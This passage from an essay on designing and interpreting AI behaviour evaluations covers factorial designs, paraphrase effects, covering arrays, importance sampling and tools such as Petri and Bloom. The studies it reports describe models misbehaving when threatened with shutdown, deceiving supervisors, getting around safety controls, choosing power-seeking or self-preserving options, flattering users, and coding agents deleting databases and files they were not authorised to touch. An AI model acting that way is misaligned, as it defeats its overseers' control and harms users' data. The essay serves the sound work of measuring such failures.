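For DeepSeek-R1, a threat raises the misbehaviour rate by 5.6 percentage points without an opportunity and by 14.7 points with one, so the threat seems to matter more when there is an opportunity. But the threat multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 6.5 without an opportunity and by only about 2.2 with one, so the order is reversed when the effect is measured as an odds ratio. Both calculations are correct, but percentage points are more useful for estimating how many additional incidents a threat would cause.

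The interaction also varies between models. It is −7.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and +9.1 for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5.4 mini, a threat slightly lowered the rate when there was an opportunity.

### A grid with one scenario in each cell

The main part of AM-Bench crosses five kinds of threat, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of access to data, with seven industries. Zhang and colleagues wrote one scenario for each of the 35 pairings and ran each scenario 25 times per model, for 875 runs per model. Every threat is tested in every industry, so a difference between threats can't come simply from testing one in banks and another in hospitals.

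The team did not cross a third factor, the kind of opportunity, with the other two. Each scenario contains one of seven kinds, such as a chance to deceive a supervisor or get around a safety control. If the scenarios about shutdown offered easier opportunities than the others, shutdown would look like a stronger motive than it is. Threats to the agent's survival and to its goals tended to produce more misbehaviour, but Zhang and colleagues caution that they have too few scenarios to rank the threats.

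Crossing all three factors would have taken 245 scenarios, many of which would have made little sense because not every opportunity is a believable response to every threat. The team reasonably chose realism over a complete grid, but readers should treat the rate for each cell as the result of one particular story.

### Crossing a scenario with its wording

Testers can measure how much the exact wording of a scenario matters by making it a factor. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) did this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, with nine models and three scenarios. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and crossed them with five levels of seriousness. In one scenario, an agent at an industrial plant must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's approval, and the levels range from a contained leak to one that poisons a nature reserve and a school.

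They ran each of the 25 configurations 100 times. They also made two versions of each configuration, adding information that settled the dilemma one way or the other. They ran each of these 50 versions only 20 times because they planned to pool the results. The total was 3,500 runs per scenario (2,500 + 1,000) and 10,500 per model.

The paraphrases kept all the numbers and morally relevant facts, but switching between them changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points in one scenario at one level of seriousness. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. Testers who had used only one wording and 100 runs would have reported a standard error of at most 5 points.

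As the situation became more serious, the rate averaged over the paraphrases moved mostly in one direction or stayed about the same in 22 of the 27 pairings of model and scenario. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. With only one text for each price, Libert and colleagues could not have separated the effect of the price from that of the wording.

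Five paraphrases are still a small sample of the ways to describe a situation. If the rates for different paraphrases have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over five has a standard error of about 13 points as an estimate of the average across all wordings. Running each paraphrase more times does not reduce this error.

The same rewording of a prompt may also increase bad behaviour in one model and reduce it in another, or have opposite effects on the same model in two tests. In Libert and colleagues' study, each model's largest gap between paraphrases ranged from 46 points for Mistral Large to 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testers therefore can't measure the effect of a rewording on one model and use it to correct the results of others. Averages over models can hide these differences, as they did in Gringras's study of scaffolds.

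*PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of whether models grasp implied meaning, compared three prompting methods on eight models. The method had no significant effect on average accuracy, and its effect did not depend significantly on the test language or the model's origin. However, these comparisons were between groups of models, so opposite effects on two models in the same group could have cancelled out.

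### Running a fraction of the combinations

As factors are added, a full factorial design soon has too many configurations to write by hand. In a **fractional factorial** design, testers run a chosen subset of these configurations, and their choice determines which effects they cannot tell apart.

Suppose the email testers add message length to the 2×2 design but can prepare only four of the eight configurations. A standard choice is:

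| Stated goal | Manager reviews | Message | True suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Long | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | Short | 4% |
| No | No | Short | 4% |
| Yes | No | Long | 10% |

Each level appears in two rows, and each pair of levels appears in one row. The rates come from the earlier table, on the assumption that length makes no difference. The suppression rate still averages 6% for long messages and 4% for short ones, so the testers would report that length matters.

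This happens because the message is long only when the goal and the lack of review are both present or both absent. The measured difference between long and short messages therefore equals the effect of length plus half the interaction between goal and review. Statisticians call this **confounding**. The testers can remove it by running the other four configurations, but not by repeating the first four.

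Larger designs confuse main effects only with more complicated interactions. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) reports an experiment that ran all 2⁵ = 32 configurations of five factors. One factor was in the system's instructions, and the other four were manipulative styles in the user's message, such as insults or making approval conditional. A well-chosen half, 16 configurations, would confuse each main effect only with the interaction of the four other factors, which is usually small. It would confuse each two-way interaction with a three-way one.

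Twelve two-level factors have 4,096 possible configurations. A standard design that tests 32 of them separates the main effects from all two-way interactions, but it cannot separate some of those interactions from one another. About 256 configurations are enough to separate the two-way interactions as well, if interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

Such designs are most useful when each configuration is expensive to test. *TCARD* (2026) describes a way to find which of many prompt components, such as a role for the model or a request to check its work, improve its answers to arithmetic problems. The design limits the number of components in each prompt because too many instructions can make a model's answers worse. The whole search was limited to 21 evaluations.

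But fractions don't reduce the number of runs needed for a given precision. The 4-point main effect in the email example takes about 910 runs whether testers spread them over four configurations or four thousand. If software can assemble each prompt, extra configurations add almost no work. Testers can then draw the level of every factor at random for each run, as in UK AISI's twelve-factor study, and get nearly the same precision for main effects without building a fixed confounding pattern into the design.

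### Covering every pair

If testers only want to know whether any pair of levels causes a failure, not how large its effect is, they can use a **covering array**. This is a small set of configurations in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. With t = 2, the array covers every pair.

Take four two-level factors for the email assistant: the goal, the review, the length of the message and how busy the inbox is. There are 16 configurations. The four factors form six pairs, each with four combinations of levels, so the array has to cover 24 combinations. A single configuration covers six of them, one for each pair of factors. The testers can start with any configuration and keep adding ones that cover many of the missing combinations:

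| | Stated goal | Manager reviews | Message | Inbox | New combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Short | Quiet | 6 |
| 2 | No | No | Long | Busy | 6 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Long | Busy | 5 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Short | Busy | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | No | Long | Quiet | 3 |

After five configurations, all 24 combinations have appeared. The array also happens to cover 20 of the 32 possible three-way combinations.

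The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Seven configurations can cover every pair of levels among twelve two-level factors. Twenty factors with ten levels each have 10²⁰ possible configurations, but *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that one tool covered all pairs with 180 tests. Covering all four-way combinations would take roughly 20,000 tests.

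Some combinations may be impossible, and deleting the tests that contain them can leave valid combinations untested. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a word processor, where nine of 72 configurations cover every pair of font settings. Three of the nine make a character both superscript and subscript, which the program does not allow. Without those three, no test combines bold text with a red underline, although that pair is valid. Testers have to state such constraints before they build the array. In an office scenario, for example, a manager who is on holiday cannot also review every message.

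### How many factors software failures involve

The argument for covering pairs or triples of factor levels depends on failures being caused by only a few levels in combination. If no failure requires more than t particular levels, and the software behaves the same way every time, a t-way covering array will trigger every failure that the listed factors can cause.

Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence from ordinary software on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complicated flaw required four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in these collections, or in the 329 error reports the team analysed from a NASA data system, required more than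 six conditions. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, summarise the research as showing that tests of all triples of settings find about 90% of faults.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a NIST web page, calls this pattern the "interaction rule". It describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect. The evidence is also limited to failures that somebody noticed and described well enough to analyse. The medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls for lack of detail. Failures with complicated causes are probably harder to notice and describe, so the data may understate how common they are.

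The rule may not carry over to language models. Conventional programs contain explicit conditions, such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", and a test that meets the conditions triggers the fault every time. A language model may fail the same test in one run and pass it in the next. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) warn that running each combination once may not be enough for systems whose faults are random.

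Testers of conventional software also assume that one value can stand for a whole group. If a program handles the number 40 correctly, it will probably handle 41 too. With a language model, the level "a long message" includes countless possible texts, and Libert and colleagues showed that two texts with the same meaning can produce opposite behaviour. An array can therefore cover that level with a text that causes no trouble when many others would. Finally, Kuhn and colleagues doubted that their method would work as well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as an agent's does.

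The pattern fitted one early AI system less well: the planning software NASA used on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests in which trying all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the software found a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence from neural networks. It studied how well image and text classifiers perform under several disturbances at once, such as blur, low contrast and a change of scale. If the disturbances acted independently, a classifier that was correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under each one alone would be correct on about 50% under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Real disturbances often interact, so the team trained a second model on results with one or two disturbances to predict results with three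 or four. The average error was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer classifications. This suggests that pairs of disturbances account for much of the average performance of such systems, but it does not show that they account for rare failures, which hardly affect an average.

### Coverage and detectability

Suppose the email assistant has three factors with four levels each, which makes 64 configurations. The assistant suppresses the crucial message 10% of the time in one configuration and never in the other 63. Testers who run every configuration once have complete coverage but only a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

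If evaluators run all 64 configurations k times, the chance of missing the failure is 0.9ᵏ, which first falls below 5% at k = 29, or 29 × 64 = 1,856 runs. If they draw configurations uniformly at random instead, each run has a 1 in 640 chance of showing the failure. They then need 1,916 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, only 3% more than with the planned design.

The advantage of planning depends on how reliably the failing configuration fails:

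| Failure rate in the one bad configuration | Uniform random runs | Runs in complete passes through all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 191 | 64 |
| 50% | 382 | 320 |
| 10% | 1,916 | 1,856 |
| 1% | 19,172 | 19,136 |

Planning reduces the runs by two thirds when the bad configuration fails every time, because random draws repeat some configurations while missing others. If the bad configuration fails only rarely, testers have to run every configuration many times anyway, and random draws then cover the list almost as evenly as a plan does.

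A covering array of sixteen configurations can cover every pair of levels in this example, but if the testers choose the array at random, it has only a 25% chance of including the single bad configuration. Running each configuration once therefore has a 2.5% chance of showing the failure, the same as sixteen random runs.

The array fits the problem better if the failure requires only two of the three levels. Four of the 64 configurations are then bad, and the array always includes one of them. If a bad configuration fails 10% of the time, a 95% chance of seeing the failure takes 29 passes through the array, or 464 runs. Random sampling needs only 478 runs for the same chance, because it now hits a bad configuration four times as often. If a bad configuration failed every time, one pass of 16 runs would be certain to reveal the failure, while random sampling would need 47 runs for a 95% chance.

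A report that a test suite covered every pair, or even every configuration, is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of repeats and the failure rate they could have detected. Most of the 1,856 runs in the planned design go to configurations that never fail. Testers who already suspected the failing configuration could test it alone in 29 runs.

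## The case for searching where failures are likely

Testers who suspect where a system fails save the most runs when the failure is rare. If the email assistant fails on one morning in 10,000, testers who draw mornings at random need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If they can find conditions in which it fails one time in a hundred, they need about 300.

Supporters of targeted search argue that the first sighting of a serious failure matters more than any average. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a firm called PocketOS and its backup. A developer who had seen such a failure once in testing could have made the agent ask for permission before deleting a database,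 without knowing whether the failure happens in one task in a thousand or one in a million.

Targeted search can be worthwhile even if most of the testers' guesses are wrong. Suppose they have 3,000 runs and ten ideas about what might raise the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If they choose all the runs at random, they have a 26% chance of seeing the failure. If they instead give 300 runs to each idea, and each has a one-in-five chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance is 88%. If each idea has only a one-in-twenty chance of being right, the chance of seeing the failure is still 39%. Random sampling does better only if each idea has less than about a 3% chance of being right.

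Attackers also search for failures rather than drawing requests at random from ordinary traffic, so the average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what they can achieve.

### Correcting for the search

Searching does not always mean giving up on the average. In **importance sampling**, testers draw likely failures more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Let p be the probability of a situation under the target distribution and q the probability with which the testers draw it. Each run gets the weight w = p/q, and the estimated failure rate over n runs is

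(1/n) Σ w h

where h is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. A situation that testers draw fifty times too often counts one fiftieth as much, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that the testers can draw every situation in which the system might fail.

Suppose the assistant suppresses the crucial message on 10% of "handover" mornings, when the firm is moving to a rival product, and never on other mornings. One morning in 1,000 is a handover morning, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the testers draw only handover mornings, each one is 1,000 times as likely to come up as it would be in a random sample, so each run gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 1,000 runs they see about 100 failures and estimate the overall rate as 100 × (1/1,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

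When all the weights are equal, the standard error as a share of the estimate is

√( (1 − f) / (f n) )

where f is the share of runs that fail. With f = 10% and 1,000 runs, this is 9.5%. An ordinary random sample, with f at 1 in 10,000, would need about 1.1 million runs to reach the same relative precision.

The best sampling distribution q would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs. Every run would then fail with a weight equal to the overall failure rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly. But testers would need to know the failure rate already to calculate the weight, so in practice they look for a q close to the ideal one. Neyman allocation applies similar logic to whole strata, while importance sampling can give each run its own weight.

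Unequal weights can remove much of the gain from targeted search. If 99 failures have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, that one supplies half the estimate, and the 100 failures give only about as much precision as four equally weighted ones. This equivalent number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Errors in the weights also bias the estimate. If handover mornings are really one in 500, twice as common as the weights assume, the estimate is half what it should be.

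### Failures outside the search

A more serious error occurs when the search leaves out some of the failures. Suppose the assistant also fails on one in 5,000 of the other mornings, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true overall rate is now about 3 in 10,000. Testers who run only handover mornings still get an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. They have missed two thirds of the failures and can't tell from their data, because they ran no other mornings.

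Testers can make the estimate unbiased again by using random mornings for half of the 1,000 runs, which gives every situation some chance of appearing. But 500 random mornings have only about a 10% chance of including one of the unexpected failures. In about nine tests out of ten, the estimate will still be about 1 in 10,000. In the other, a single failure with a weight of 2 will raise it to about 21 in 10,000, seven times the true rate. These errors average out over many repetitions, but a company usually runs the test once.

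The ordinary draws are more useful for setting an upper limit on the rate of unexpected failures. By the rule of three, seeing none in 500 random mornings rules out rates above about 0.6%. An honest report would include both this limit and the rate of known failures, which is about 0.01% of mornings. The limit is 60 times the known rate, and searching harder among handover mornings would not lower it.

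### Estimating the rate of rare answers

A language model's answer is itself a random draw, so testers can apply importance sampling to the answers as well as to the situations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for single requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safeguards. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, they were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

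The team then tried to measure these small probabilities with fewer answers. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make a copy that was more likely to answer harmfully, drew answers from the copy, and weighted each one by

(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the altered copy)

Each probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate both probabilities exactly, whereas the email testers had to estimate how common handover mornings are.

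Multiplying the ratios for every token can make the weights very uneven. If each of an answer's 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the altered copy, the answer's weight is about 1/17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the copy close to the original. They could blend the two models' probabilities at every token. They could also let the copy write only the first part of an answer and have the original finish it, so that the later tokens didn't affect the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that brought the copy closest to the ideal distribution.

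In most cases, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The team reports 10- to 20-fold savings and says that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for two behaviours that harmless questions can provoke, flattering agreement and invented facts. For these, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for the rarer behaviour. The savings do not include the computing needed to prepare the altered copy or to calculate every answer's probability under both models.

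The comparison is strongest for probabilities well above 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one failure on average, but 37% of such samples contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the ordinary sample had found no failures. This made sense for comparing ratios, but it removed the cases that ordinary sampling was least able to check. For one request, the method estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about five times in a trillion, which is too rare for ordinary sampling to confirm. The estimate could be wrong if the altered copy seldom produces the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give. Mixing the two models ensures that any answer Phi-4 can give could be drawn, but 1,000 draws may still miss an important group of answers.

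Measuring very low failure rates also requires a very reliable judge. The team used another language model to decide which answers were harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model under test never gave a harmful one. The judge cannot have been that unreliable on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests. But it may make different mistakes on other models' answers, and the team acknowledges that such judges are fallible.

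Wording matters here too, as in Libert and colleagues' scenarios. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated rates of harmful answers often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's rate rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the change, but ordinary sampling from the worst paraphrases also produced harmful answers sooner.

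### From the worst requests to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues use the same kind of probability to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more requests than anyone tested. They define a request's **elicitation probability** as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain requests with higher probabilities than a small test does. The method estimates how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.

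If an elicitation probability is written as 10 to the power −z, then z is 3 for a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that z for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests rises tenfold. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (z = 3) and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100 (z = 2), the factor is two thirds. The worst request in 10,000 should then have z = 1.33, or about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 should have z = 0.89, or about 13%.

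The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability p to the score −log(−log p). If the pattern holds, the highest scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

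To check the forecasts, the team generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within one order of magnitude of the true value, compared with 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

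Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one particular sentence, which the team could calculate without sampling any answers. A model can output the same information in many other words, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers per request and looked for key terms anywhere in them. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request's probability would exceed 50%.

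The team also tested forecasts of whether any of 100,000 instructions, each setting a model up as some kind of assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test set had yet made the model favour the bad option. Developers would most want a forecast in those cases.

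A deployment can also be risky even if no single request is especially risky. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person gets a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, by adding up the chances across all requests, including those in the extended part of the line.

Forecasts of this kind can help testers direct a search. The team had two models that could write test requests, a cheap one and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They used small samples from each to forecast which would find the worse request on the same budget. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, where a wrong choice would have mattered most.

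All this assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set. Suppose the email assistant behaves worst in hospitals, but the test set contains only law firms. The ten highest scores will then come from the worst law-firm inboxes, and the line will predict how risk grows as more law firms use the product, but not what happens in hospitals. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of request, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new purposes for it. Their largest simulated deployments were also thousands of times smaller than those of popular products. They expect the line to extend to that scale but haven't shown that it does.

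The paper treats forecasting and searching as methods with different risks. A search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A forecast avoids the first problem but depends on a representative sample, and the paper suggests that developers use both.

### Auditors that write their own tests

Writing scenarios by hand limits how much testers can search, so researchers increasingly use language models to do this work. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such searches, in October 2025 with 111 test instructions that it had tried on 14 models. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation software. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI has used it to study whether models sabotage AI research.

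A Petri test starts from a **seed**, a short written instruction that describes the situation to explore. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, gives the example of a seed about a user in a manic episode that tests whether the model flatters the user instead of helping. A language model called the auditor uses this one paragraph to invent the user, write the target model's instructions and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. It also makes up the results of any tools the target uses. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as flattery, citing specific messages to explain its scores.

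When an approach doesn't work, the auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. This helps it find more failures, but the measured rate is then closer to the chance of at least one failure across several attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of failing on each of ten independent attempts, the auditor will find a failure in about 40% of conversations. Users who ask once would see the failure an eighth as often.

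Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains how its staff develop seeds. They collect many ideas, including unlikely ones, write rough versions, and drop those that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to tell them anything. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and rewrite the seeds after reading the transcripts. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it means that the collection does not represent any population of users. (Testers who keep the seeds on which a model failed and then report its failure rate from the same runs make a further mistake, known as circular analysis.)

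Anthropic ran 181 seeds on each model with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. It warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparisons, because their absolute size depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of seeds that give a model the opportunity to show each behaviour. Adding more seeds that tempt a model to deceive its user could raise its deception score without any change in the model, just as splitting one level into three raised the email assistant's average.

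Comparisons between models are safer, but they also depend on the seeds. If one model tends to deceive people when it faces shutdown and another when money is at stake, the mix of seeds determines which looks worse. The 1,086 scores are also clustered in only 181 situations.

The new version of the tool also showed that a more natural test can detect less misbehavior. Anthropic rewrote seeds and filtered the auditor's messages to make the tests more realistic, partly by placing opportunities to misbehave later in the conversations, among mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff who read the transcripts found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity. A lower score could therefore mean that a model had behaved better or that it had not noticed the opportunity.

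### What an elicitation rate measures

Petri explores many behaviours at once, while its companion tool, Bloom, tests a single behaviour in depth. A seed in Petri is an instruction, but in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) it is a file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use and how long the conversations should be. In the original version, one model analysed the behaviour, invented scenarios likely to bring it out, and acted them out with the target. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, turns the description into Petri seeds and a scoring guide, and Petri's auditor then conducts the conversations.

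Bloom's main result is the **elicitation rate**, the share of conversations that score at least 7. In the original version, each conversation ended when the behaviour appeared or the turns ran out. The rate therefore measures how often a model succeeded in eliciting the behaviour, using scenarios that it or another model had designed for that purpose. Gupta and colleagues say they have no true prevalence to compare it with.

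Bloom's developers tested whether the tool could detect differences they had created. They secretly instructed a model to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or becoming increasingly cheerful, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviors, with 50 conversations each. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model already showed about as often. Because the effects were deliberately strong, the experiment shows that Bloom can detect large differences but doesn't establish whether it can detect small ones.

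The scores also agreed fairly well with people's. On 40 transcripts, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.86 with the human one. Gupta and colleagues note that they refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by this model and one other, which probably helped both.

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of target. When different auditors acted out the same scenarios, most found a gap of about six points out of ten between the normal model and the one told to grow more cheerful, but GPT-5 found a gap of one point. Gupta and colleagues separately tested whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging. They changed the test's settings and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples in the seed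 and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every case, so that finding is fairly secure, though the order of the other three is not.

Removing conversations that the judge rated unrealistic or invalid, or in which the target seemed to detect the test, slightly raised the rate of self-favouring. This filtering may improve the test, but the new rate describes a different set of conversations.

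Testers can have people review scenarios before running them. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) combined scenarios from Bloom and Petri with ones they wrote themselves, and had people screen the machine-written ones for realism, difficulty and relevance. They ran the resulting 904 scenarios on 24 models. People who rated 100 of the scenarios gave them 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.17 for how well they tested the intended behaviour. The team accepted the lower plausibility score because some scenarios were deliberate attacks.

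Pass rates ranged from 42.8% to 90.0%, and 216 of the 276 possible pairs of models differed significantly. That is good evidence about which models handle these pressures better. A 90% pass rate does not mean that users will see a failure in one conversation out of ten, partly because some scenarios applied further pressure only after the model had begun to give way. Human raters and the judge put 70% of a sample of scenarios in the same category (pass, borderline or fail) but seldom picked the same specific faults, so developers who want to know what to fix will need to read the transcripts themselves.

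### Discarding scenarios that tell testers nothing

Many generated scenarios are near-copies of others, or so easy or so hard that every model gets the same result. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time in 40% of the scenarios and never in the rest, and a better model fails half as often. Over all the scenarios, their failure rates are 8% and 4%, and telling them apart with 80% power takes about 550 runs per model. If testers keep only the scenarios where failures occur, the rates are 20% and 10%, and about 200 runs per model are enough. But these rates no longer describe the original collection. To recover the 8%, testers need to know that they discarded 60% of the scenarios and that the model never fails in those.

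Qu and colleagues built such a filter into their test of coding agents. They wanted to know how often an agent given a harmless task, such as tidying a folder, also does something the user did not authorise, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. They wrote 101 starting scenarios and used software to make five variants of each, changing the wording of the request, the files, the distractions, the possible violations and how clearly the user had set limits.

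The first check rejected any variant that matched an earlier one in the kind of violation, the actions involved, the set of possible violations and the layout of the files. Another check ran three scripted agents, which were cautious, moderate and careless. A scenario passed only if each less careful agent committed every violation that the more careful ones did, and the careless agent committed at least one that the cautious agent did not. A scenario would fail if even the cautious agent committed every possible violation, or if the careless agent had none to commit.

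The filter removed only 5 of 505 candidates, all duplicates. The writers had deliberately built opportunities for violations into the starting scenarios, so they had done most of the selection before the software ran. Passing the filter did not guarantee that a scenario would distinguish between real agents. In one repetition of the study, four of the 24 kinds of scenario, which made up 62 of the 500 tests, produced no violations from any agent product. The filter also missed a faulty scoring rule. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 violations the software had recorded. The six disputed violations all came from one kind of scenario, in which an empty record of the files could trigger the scoring rule.

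Still, the collection could easily detect large differences. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed violations in 27.7% of tests in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask the user more often. With about 500 tests for each product, a gap that size cannot be due to chance.

The study also shows how much an effect can depend on which scenarios testers select. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Qu and colleagues tested requests that listed what the agent was allowed to touch, then compared them with the same requests without that list. Removing the list raised the violation rate of Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, from 0% to 17.1%. In the 500 filtered scenarios, where the other four features also varied, the rate was 11.8% with explicit limits and 14.4% without them, a difference of 2.6 points.

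Qu and colleagues interpret the larger number as the effect in situations that are especially sensitive to the wording, and the smaller one as the average over a broader population. That is plausible, but the second comparison is imprecise because it used different scenarios for each condition, with fewer than 170 in each. Its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +10 points, which includes no effect but excludes an effect of 17 points. Results from the hand-picked set were not very stable either. With another underlying model, two versions of the set gave violation rates of 21.1% and 6.6% for requests without the list. The 76 scenarios clearly show that unclear permissions can cause harm, but to estimate how much harm clearer permissions would prevent among customers, a developer would need to know how often customers' requests resemble these scenarios.

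## Do failures lie where testers expect them?

Targeted search and unequal quotas save runs only if the system fails more often in the situations that testers favour. Software engineers have argued since the late 1970s about how often testers guess right. Thayer, Lipow and Nelson (1978) recommended random tests for a program's final check, but Myers (1979) called random testing "probably the poorest" way to choose tests.

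### Simulated programs

Most of the debate concerns **partition testing**, in which testers divide a program's possible inputs into groups and run at least one test from each. This is stratified sampling used to find at least one failure rather than to estimate an average. Many engineers assumed that it must beat random testing because it uses knowledge about the program.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random and partition testing by simulation and found little difference. Each simulated program had 25 or 50 groups of inputs, and partition testing ran one test per group. In each group, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 5%. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests. If dividing up the inputs takes much work, a tester might do better to run a few more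 random tests.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so surprising that they tried to overturn it. When they repeated one of the simulations, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. They then varied the number of bad groups, how uniformly those groups failed and how many tests each group received. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They pointed out one weakness in the model, which was that its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should.

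The gap widened when the groups with high failure rates were also small, so that random tests seldom reached them. At worst, random testing was 77% as effective as partition testing. Another simulation had 24 such "hidden" groups. Partition testing was clearly better when each hidden group had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, and random testing was better when that chance was 0.1%.

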